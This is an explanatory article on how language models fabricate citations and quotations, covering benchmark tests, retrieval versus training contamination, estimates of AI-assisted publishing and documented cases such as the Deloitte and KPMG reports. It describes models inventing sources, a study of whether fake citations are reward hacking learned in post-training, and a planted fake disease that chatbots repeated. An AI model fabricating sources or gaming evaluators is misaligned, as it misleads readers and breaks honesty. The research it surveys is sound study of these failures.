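# How fabrications in AI-drafted public writing spread, and whether they damage later AI models

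## What AI fabrications are and how they can travel from a draft to a training corpus

An AI fabrication, which researchers also call a hallucination, is something a language model invents and states as fact, such as a source, quotation, person or finding. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 people have used them to draft news articles, consultancy reports, research papers and court filings. Some of these texts go out under a human name with the fabrications still in them. Other writers and AI search tools may then repeat the fabrications, and developers may collect the texts, along with much else from the web, to train new models. Whether and how often each of these steps happens, and whether the new models are worse as a result, are separate questions, and the evidence on them is very uneven.

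### How a model produces a citation to nothing

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions fit that text better. Developers then train the model further, but predicting the next word remains its basic capability, as *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* explains.

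The model learns the form of a citation from this procedure: surnames, a year, a title in the usual words of the field, a journal, and a volume number. It doesn't get a catalogue of existing works to consult. It can fill the form with likely parts even when no real work combines them.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". The answers also named three universities and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. Any of the titles would suit a computer scientist in Kalai's specialty, but all three are wrong. The years are wrong too, because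 the dissertation dates from 2001.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining pushes models towards fabrication even when every sentence in the corpus is true. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns that recur everywhere. Birthdays follow no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. In a simplified setting, the rate of fabrication after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If 20% of birthdays appear once, for example, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the corpus mentions them so often. An obscure article's authors and page numbers are much more like birthdays.

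### Four kinds of error

Suppose a consultant has a model draft a report on hospital night shifts. In this fictional example, one article on the subject exists, "Night Work and Reaction Time in Ward Nurses" (Okafor and Lind, 2016), which timed forty nurses pressing a button. The draft could go wrong in four ways.

- A fabricated reference: the draft cites "Sleep Debt on Rotating Wards" by Hartley and Osei, from 2018. No such article exists.
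- A real reference with wrong details: the draft cites the 2016 article but gives its authors as Okafor, Brandt and Silva.
- A misattributed citation: every detail of the 2016 article is right, but the draft cites it for the claim that night shifts double medication errors. Okafor and Lind never measured medication errors.
- An invented fact or quotation without a source: a ward manager in Leeds says that "half my staff are asleep by four". Nobody spoke to a ward manager.

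Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. A database search exposes most fabricated references, and a field-by-field comparison exposes wrong details. To catch a misattributed citation, a checker has to read the cited work, and for an invented quotation the checker has nothing to look up. Research has concentrated on errors that software can check. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), for instance, distinguishes nonexistent papers from real papers cited with corrupted details. Much less is known about misattributed citations and invented quotations, more because they are hard to check than because they appear to be rare.

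Fabricated citations can be hard to spot when they mix real details with false ones. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models named a real paper but got its authors wrong, they typically kept the first author and made up the rest. One model gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study but the identification number of an orthodontics paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls attaching a working identifier to the wrong details "identifier hijacking". A reviewer who clicks the link sees a real paper and may not check whether it matches the citation.

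Researchers also define "fabricated" differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. Topaz and colleagues treat a real title with invented authors as a real paper with errors, but *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* counts it as a fabricated citation. *CiteAudit* (2026), a set of test cases for reference checkers, labels any citation with errors in two or more fields a hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, uses a stricter rule. It counted a reference only if repeated manual searches found no matching publication and some of the reference's information was demonstrably false. A missing author or journal name did not count.

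### The path in five steps

Five things must happen for a fabrication in the consultant's draft to damage a later model, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Step | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A model puts a fabrication into a text | Tests in which researchers prompt models and check every output |
| Publication | A person publishes the text without removing the fabrication | A false item in print, and grounds for blaming a model for it |
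| Repetition | Other authors copy the item | The same distinctive item in later works, with dates that fit copying |
| Retrieval or training | An AI search tool fetches the text, or a developer trains a model on it | A link from an AI answer to the page, or the text itself in a training corpus |
| Effect on later output | Answers become worse because of the text | A comparison of the same system with and without the text |

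Evidence about one step does not carry over to the next. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models 69 biomedical passages, each with a reference missing, and asked for the reference. Fabrication rates differed almost tenfold between models. This is evidence about drafts, so it cannot show how many fabricated references authors catch before they submit. Similarly, an audit of published papers cannot show which model produced an error.

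AI-fabricated references are hard to identify in published work because people misprinted references long before language models existed, and databases have gaps. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore uses the rate of unmatched references (those not found in its databases) from before language models as a baseline, and attributes only the excess to AI. This method estimates the rate of fabrication across a whole literature but cannot identify which references a model invented.

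When two papers cite the same non-existent reference, one author may have copied it from the other, or a model may have invented the same reference for both. A result from Topaz and colleagues makes copying the more likely explanation when the details are identical. Fifty of their passages had been published with a fabricated reference. When the models fabricated a reference for the same passages, they generally produced a different one. Title similarity to the published fabrication averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched. The result also gives no sign that the models had learned the published fabrications, but this is weak evidence because some of the models may predate the papers.

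### Retrieval and training

Retrieval means looking up documents when a question comes in, so that a model can answer from them without having been trained on them. An AI search tool searches the web and puts passages from the results into the model's input, and the model writes an answer, usually with links. A new page can therefore affect answers as soon as the search index includes it.

In the experiment reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers published 27 articles, some about a concept they had made up, and queried ten AI search platforms daily for 15 days. Citations built up faster on some platforms than on others. The researchers deleted all the articles after taking their measurements on day 11, and citations fell but did not stop. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, still cited the deleted material about the made-up concept on days 12 to 15, and several other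 platforms kept citing deleted articles at a low level, probably from cached copies or stale indexes.

An answer that cites a bad page may still be correct, so testing whether it is wrong takes a controlled setting. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) started with 10,000 real web pages, added AI-written pages, some of them deliberately misleading, over 20 rounds, and compared the resulting answers with answers that people had validated.

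Falsehoods take much longer to reach a model through training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that a pretrained model reflects text up to a fixed date, its knowledge cutoff. A falsehood that appears after that date can influence what a model learns only when the developer makes a new one, and only if the page gets through the developer's collection and filtering and the new model picks up that particular statement. Deleting the page afterwards doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

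An outside observer can easily confuse the two routes. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and mentioned it in blogs and in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explained that the preprints barely hid that they were fake. The main author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still began suggesting bixonimania after ruling out more common conditions, and a peer-reviewed journal article cited it as an emerging condition.

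Osmanovic Thunström meant the exercise to show students how training data shapes models. But by the same account, the blogs and preprints were picked up "immediately", which fits retrieval better than training. Distinguishing the two would require asking the same model the same questions with web search off. Because a person planted the falsehood deliberately, the case is evidence about what happens after publication, not about AI drafting.

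### False statements and shifted style

A training corpus has factual contamination if it contains specific false statements, as it would if a developer included the bixonimania preprints. It has distributional contamination if model-written text shifts its style, variety or rare content, whether or not that text is false.

The familiar signs of AI use in writing are words such as "delve", "underscore", "intricate" and "pivotal", which models favour. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 such words in the full text of 207,111 papers and found them 2.6 times as frequent by 2025 as in 2015–2019. That increase doesn't measure falsehood, because it can come from accurate papers whose prose a model polished, and a hoax that a person writes unaided doesn't add to it.

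People often treat evidence of model collapse as evidence that models repeat fabrications, and vice versa. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality or variety when developers train models over generations on earlier models' output. It mainly affects the overall distribution of what a model writes. A model could lose much of its variety without ever repeating the Hartley and Osei reference. If a chatbot recommends treatment for bixonimania, that doesn't show whether its prose is becoming more uniform.

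### How much published writing is AI-assisted

Researchers can use the same telltale words to estimate how much of a literature was written with help from large language models (LLMs). *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates the share at 89% of biomedical papers in December 2025, with a standard error of three percentage points. The estimates were 52% for 2024 and 77% for 2025 as a whole. They are based on about 1.2 million open-access papers and a list of 379 words that fit any research topic and had become markedly more common after ChatGPT's release.

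The method estimates AI assistance across many papers but can't show whether any single paper was assisted. It compares how many papers contain a word with how many would have contained it if language models did not exist. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the second number by fitting a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022 and extending it. For the word "these", the line predicted 33% of abstracts in December 2025, and the actual share was 50%. The 17-point difference is a minimum estimate of the share of abstracts written with AI assistance. The true share must be higher, since some of the assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway.

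The correction takes a little algebra. Let β be the share of papers with AI assistance, *h* the share of unassisted papers that contain the word, and *m* the share of assisted papers that contain it. The observed share *q* is then a blend of the two groups:

*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*m*, and therefore β = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *m*, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, which for "these" is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. To turn this minimum into an estimate, the researchers counted papers containing any word from a large group. If the group is big enough, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so *m* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true β. If the group is too big, nearly every unassisted paper contains one as well, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers chose the group that gave the highest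 minimum within a set margin of error. 王 (2026) reported in the Chinese science press, in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, that for abstracts from 2024 the same team's earlier method gave at least 13.5% and the new one gives 31%.

The method's weak point is that it extrapolates the unassisted word frequencies along a straight line. In simulated data the procedure came within two percentage points of the right answer, but the simulation supplied those frequencies directly and so did not test the extrapolation. The estimate is too high if people have picked up models' vocabulary by reading it, and too low if authors remove the telltale words. Saad and Ting faced the same problem in astronomy and tried three baselines. Their main estimate for 2025 is 54% of papers. Other baselines could raise it by as much as 26 percentage points, and no variation they tried brought it below 36%. Surveys offer some independent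 support for high figures. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing.

None of these methods checks whether a statement is true, so their estimates of AI-assisted writing are not estimates of false writing. Much of the assistance seems to be help with English. The biomedical estimate for 2025 was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. In astronomy, Saad and Ting read 513 statements in which authors declared that they had used a model, and in almost all of them the authors gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. But authors who declare their use may well be those with the least to hide, and only 0.81% of the 2025 papers carried a declaration.

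According to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health-informatics articles, AI assistance is not simply a sign of poor work. The study identified assisted papers with a classifier trained on abstracts, which cannot be used to check whether references exist. Andrew Gray of University College London, whom 王 cites, says current detection tools cannot separate text that a model wrote from text that it polished. The 89% can include both authors who compiled their references by hand and had ChatGPT correct the grammar, and authors who had it write the paper and supply the references.

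## Controlled tests of how often models invent sources, and why

Researchers can measure the risk of letting ChatGPT supply an author's references by sending a model the same kind of request many times and looking up every reference it gives. The share of invented references in their results ranges from almost none to almost all. Much of the difference comes from which model they tested and whether it could look anything up.

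### References from memory

Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models to supply the missing references for 69 biomedical passages. The models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026. None could search the web. Each had to give a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, either a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a number in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The researchers used two wordings of the request, repeated the runs and collected 24,518 usable responses.

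They then searched for every title in PubMed and three other indexes and checked close matches by hand. In 55.4% of responses, the models fabricated the reference, meaning no index contained a paper with that title. In 30.9% they named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, in 12.0% they named a real paper without a working identifier, and in 1.7% they declined to answer. Only 14.9% of all responses had every field right.

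Author names caused most of the errors in references to real papers. Among those with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Invented co-authors, the usual error, are easy to miss in a text that cites the paper as "Okafor et al." Models that found real papers about equally often could also differ greatly in how well they named the authors:

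| Model | Responses naming a real paper with a working identifier | Share of these with the right authors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 19.9%.

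The overall fabrication rate of 55.4% depends heavily on the mix of models, which included some very small ones. Mistral's Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of the time and never produced a real paper with a working identifier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0% of the time. An author is better off with Opus 4.8 if a refusal leads them to search a database, but perhaps not if they ask another model instead.

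Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of requests, while every other model declined fewer than 3%. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always found the fewest real papers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2% of responses, against 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Whether the public could download a model made less difference than its size. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, fabricated 33.6% of the time, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

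The five models first released in 2026 did better as a group, fabricating 35.3% of responses and getting every field right in 31.8%. Topaz and colleagues point out that part of that improvement may come from more recent training data. The test may also overrepresent hard cases, since 50 of the 69 passages had already been published with a fabricated reference. The request required a complete reference, so a less strict request might produce different rates.

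*Citing Less Critically* (2026), a larger experiment on a different set of passages, found a similar spread. Six models filled 63,944 places where a citation belonged. The share of their references that matched a record in Dimensions, a bibliographic database, ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. To see how many of the rest were fabricated, the researchers had another model, with web search, check 100 unmatched titles from each of two models. It judged 97 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's titles and 79 of GPT-5.1's to be hallucinated, including some real works under inaccurate titles. GPT-5.1's other 21 titles were correct, but the matching had missed them.

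Models do much better in at least one field. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law, where software can check each cited section against a collection of statutes. The best models almost never cited a section that doesn't exist, even from memory. Together, the 33 models invented 19,815 citations, of which 16,209 named a law that is not in the statute book. Most of those came from two models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. Models probably do better here because a country has far fewer statutes than medicine has papers, and lawyers cite the same ones repeatedly.

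### When the model can search

With web search, a model can copy real titles and authors instead of composing them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied the sources directly. They gave eleven models the titles and abstracts of 30 real papers and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. No model averaged more than 1.2% invented references per request. One of the eleven, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had named a real paper with a working identifier only 13.1% of the time in the biomedical test. The tasks differ, but the gap is so large that having real papers to copy from probably explains most of it.

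In ordinary use the model has to find the papers itself, and then has to read them. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested both steps. They held conversations of three questions each with a range of models and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate system took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source and fetched its full text where possible. It then judged whether the source existed with the details given, and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for questions about scientific research, as percentages of the claims checked:

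| Model | Source missing or details wrong | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Both models ran in their standard reasoning settings. Search cut reference errors to about 7%, but unsupported claims were still at least four times as common as reference errors. For example, one model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reference checker would miss this error because the paper exists and the citation details were correct.

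Fan and colleagues say the models made unsupported claims partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias more often, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 did worse. The questions were also designed to be hard, with half based on papers that had only 5 to 30 citations.

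The figures for unsupported claims are less certain than those for reference errors. On a sample of about 120 claims, the automated judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about references but 87.9% about content. Even if the judge had wrongly marked the claim as unsupported in every disagreement about content, unsupported claims would still outnumber reference errors.

Search did not always lower hallucination rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 44.8% to 33.0%.

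Models can also fail to use evidence that a search has already found. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models checked fact sheets containing an out-of-date line, with a fixed set of search results to consult. Their citations for the outdated claim misrepresented the source in 1.4% of cases (7 of 485) when they caught the line, and in 58% (53 of 91) when they missed it or passed the whole sheet as accurate. This is consistent with models settling on a claim and then attaching a source to it, although the figures don't establish which came first.

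Models still get bibliographic details wrong when they can search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 papers and asked for complete references. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on memory even with search on, though search engines may also index new papers poorly. The share of entirely correct references rose to 78.3% when the models revised them against records that software had fetched from bibliographic databases.

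Search also has no effect if the model doesn't use it. When *NitiBench+* gave its models a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of their citations. Several small models rarely or never called the tool and kept inventing citations. The worst of them invented 23.8% of the sections it cited.

### How small error rates add up

An error rate of 7% may sound tolerable, but a report or paper contains many references. If each of *n* references has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one error is therefore

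1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At an error rate of 7%, the chance of at least one error in 20 references is 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%. An author who pasted in those 20 references without checking them would introduce 1.4 errors on average. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error is still 18% for 20 references and 63% for a review article with 100.

The 77% is only a rough guide. The figure of about 7% from Fan and colleagues is a share of claims, not of references, and it includes real works with wrong details. Errors are also probably not independent, since a model with little information about a subject is likely to get several references on it wrong. Fan and colleagues also found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. If errors cluster but the average error rate stays the same, fewer than 77% of documents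 would contain an error, but the affected documents would contain more errors each.

### The models of late 2026

Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" in its weekly roundup of 28 November, *Weekend reads* (2026). The headline probably refers to *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford University study that was in the news that week. Губайловский had reported the study in Russian four days earlier, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more").

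Queen and Zou tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations when given the same prompts, though some models still did.

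The study classifies the finding as "expired", meaning that the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. If the effect is simply the fabrication rate, a rate of up to 11%, a fifth of the original 55%, would still count as expired. Two related problems, invented software package names and hallucinations in niche subjects, had weakened but not expired.

These results look much better than the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for models released in 2026, but the newest models in the Stanford study came out several months later, and the tasks differ in difficulty. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite and stay with famous ones, while a model filling a gap in a biomedical passage has to find a source on that exact point. The headline is therefore roughly right for the best recent models on a fairly easy task, but not yet for small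 or older models or for obscure subjects. It also doesn't address fabrications already in print, which *LLM hallucinations in the wild* conservatively estimates at 146,932 for 2025 alone.

### Why models invent sources

The simplest explanation is that the model does not know the answer. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well three models could name who wrote papers in eight fields. For papers with at most two citations, the hallucination rate was above 98% for every model. The rate fell as the number of citations rose in all 24 combinations of model and field. Frequently cited papers appear more often in training corpora, so the result fits the earlier argument about rarely mentioned facts. The models in the biomedical test also generally made up new references instead of repeating fabrications already in print, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

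A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one, as Claude Opus 4.8 did half the time. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead because the usual way of scoring them discourages declining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests tend to end up with models that guess.

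A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer loses *c* points and the model has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A further experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this account. They asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to admit ignorance about the invented works and struggled more with the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to give a guess some chance of being right. But neither this experiment nor the argument about scoring measures how much fabrication the scoring causes.

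A more specific possibility is that training rewards answers for looking well sourced. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, in stages known together as post-training. Someone who compares two answers without looking up the citations can't tell a fabricated reference from a real one, and may prefer the answer with more references. A model could then learn to supply references whether or not they exist. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

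Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea with 900 questions in law, medicine and computing-related science. The questions fell into three equal groups:

- questions whose answers call for well-known works
- questions about real but obscure works, with between 2 and 49 citations
- questions for which no correct citation exists, so that any citation is a fabrication

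A model that only lacks knowledge should do about equally badly on the last two groups, because it can't produce a correct citation for either. A model that training has rewarded for fabricating might treat them differently, because the honest response is to name a source for one group and to say that none exists for the other. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, and publicly registered the predictions and methods before querying any of the models.

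Fabrication was far more common after post-training (56.7%) than before it (4.8%). These figures compare versions of the same models, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the increase. But a model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text and may seldom cite a source, which would give it few opportunities to invent one.

Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models but not of the original pretrained ones. The changes in the two groups differed by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 points when the analysis included three more models. Longer answers don't fully explain the effect, because asking for citations raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than asking for an answer of similar length did, although the preregistered analysis gave only 12.6.

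Another registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if fabrication is reward hacking, post-training would increase it most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest. The increase showed no such pattern. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so it could have missed one. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly negative.

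Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the cited works existed. It gave the higher score to the answers of post-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who didn't check the citations would therefore reward adding them, real or invented, but this doesn't show that any developer's training did so.

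Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are possibly reward hacking, but that this is "not proven". Models could produce the same results just by doing what users ask, as post-training teaches them to, because a model that has to supply sources it doesn't know can only invent them. The tests were also limited to open models of moderate size, and only one person labelled the answers used to check the automated judge. The judge sometimes failed to confirm real works when its web lookups worked badly, which made some fabrication rates too high. To settle whether reward hacking is the cause, researchers would have to train the same model under different rewards and compare how often each version fabricates.

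## Documented cases in newspapers, consultancies, governments and books

Laboratory tests examine only the draft. Whether a fabrication reaches print depends on the people who write, edit and approve the text. Most of what is known about their role comes from publications in which journalists or academics found fabrications. The six main cases here range from a newspaper supplement to a national policy. In some, the people responsible admitted using AI, while in others critics inferred it from the errors.

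### A newspaper supplement that nobody reviewed

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times came with a 64-page summer guide. Its reading list included *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende, a real novelist who has written no such book. More than half of the titles on the list were fake, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the same guide.

Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer, had produced the list with AI for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Buscaglia said he sometimes used AI for background and normally checked the results, but had not this time. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a marketing executive at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the section. The paper had never routinely reviewed inserts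 from King Features. Willison (2025) quotes the executive as saying this was mainly because the material came from a newspaper publisher.

Readers found the problem within two days. A book podcaster known as Tina Books posted a picture of the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky, as Futurism reported. King Features fired Buscaglia, saying he had not disclosed his use of AI. The chief executive of Chicago Public Media apologised for the errors and for not telling readers that the section came from outside the newsroom. Subscribers did not have to pay for that day's premium edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*.

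WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* quotes an email in which Buscaglia took all the blame and said the mistake had nothing to do with the Sun-Times. But the Sun-Times shared the responsibility, because it printed the section without reading it.

### Deloitte's citations for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Two government departments have since released their correspondence about the report, so its drafting is unusually well documented.

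The client had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used AI at the end of the project, according to its letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). Staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running on OpenAI's models, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

The published report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. The report also cited an apparently non-existent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to a journalist's query released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify software design principles, although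 the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report's summary of the court case also contained errors, and CFO Dive, citing the Associated Press, reported that the original document included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte said in its letter that staff had given the AI tool, MyAssist, the complete source list along with the draft citations. That makes the invented books harder to explain, because the models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested rarely invented references when they had real papers to cite. The letter doesn't establish why it happened, but MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were older than most models in that kind of test, and the source list may have been less complete than the letter suggests.

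Deloitte's team had received training that stressed comparing AI output with source materials, and it reviewed the output before using it. By Deloitte's own account, the review corrected some errors and missed others. SightsIn Plus reported that Christopher Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, identified many of the errors it missed. The Australian Financial Review put questions to Deloitte and the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

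Deloitte and its client then disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance on 2 September that it had advised its client of "the nature and cause of the errors". The client replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never said that generative AI was the cause. It also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged that staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI, and it demanded the final instalment back.

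Deloitte repaid that instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. Two Greens senators called the refund measly in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). At a Senate hearing, the Finance Department described Deloitte's behaviour as "troubling" but would not call it unethical.

Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. In its letter accompanying the corrected report, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published on 3 October, Deloitte said the methodology now recorded the agreed use of AI on the code, but it did not mention the use of AI on the citations. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

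### KPMG's examples of AI at work

KPMG, another of the Big Four accounting firms, published a report in October 2025 about companies using AI agents to serve customers. The report had been public for about eight months when GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, examined its 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that only five of them accurately pointed to real sources.

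According to the findings quoted in Going Concern, 28 of the remaining 40 citations gave a real source a paraphrased title or false details, and the other 12 were too vague or flawed to resolve. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* described 40 citation titles as fake, but under the definitions used for research papers, most of the 28 would count as real references with wrong details and the 12 as unmatched references.

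Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, Britain's National Health Service and the bank UBS each told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Their denials are stronger evidence against KPMG's report than GPTZero's analysis, because they do not depend on GPTZero's software or on its commercial interest in finding hallucinations.

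KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI, and The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* suggests careless use of AI search as a likely cause. That would fit the large number of garbled references to real sources. But consultants can exaggerate what a company does without AI, so the denials alone do not show that a model wrote the false descriptions.

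### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 the White House released a report on chronic illness in American children, produced by a commission of Cabinet officials and government scientific leaders under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later, NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not appear to exist.

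The reporters checked tables of contents and wrote to the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had researched adolescent anxiety but had not written the paper attributed to her. When the reporters searched Google for the exact title of a study on oral corticosteroids for asthma, the only result was the MAHA report.

NOTUS also found that the report cited studies for claims they did not support. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy works at least as well as medication, but the review had not looked at therapy. One study it cited on children's sleep had used college students. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) counted the original seven differently, as four nonexistent papers and three real ones that the report mischaracterised.

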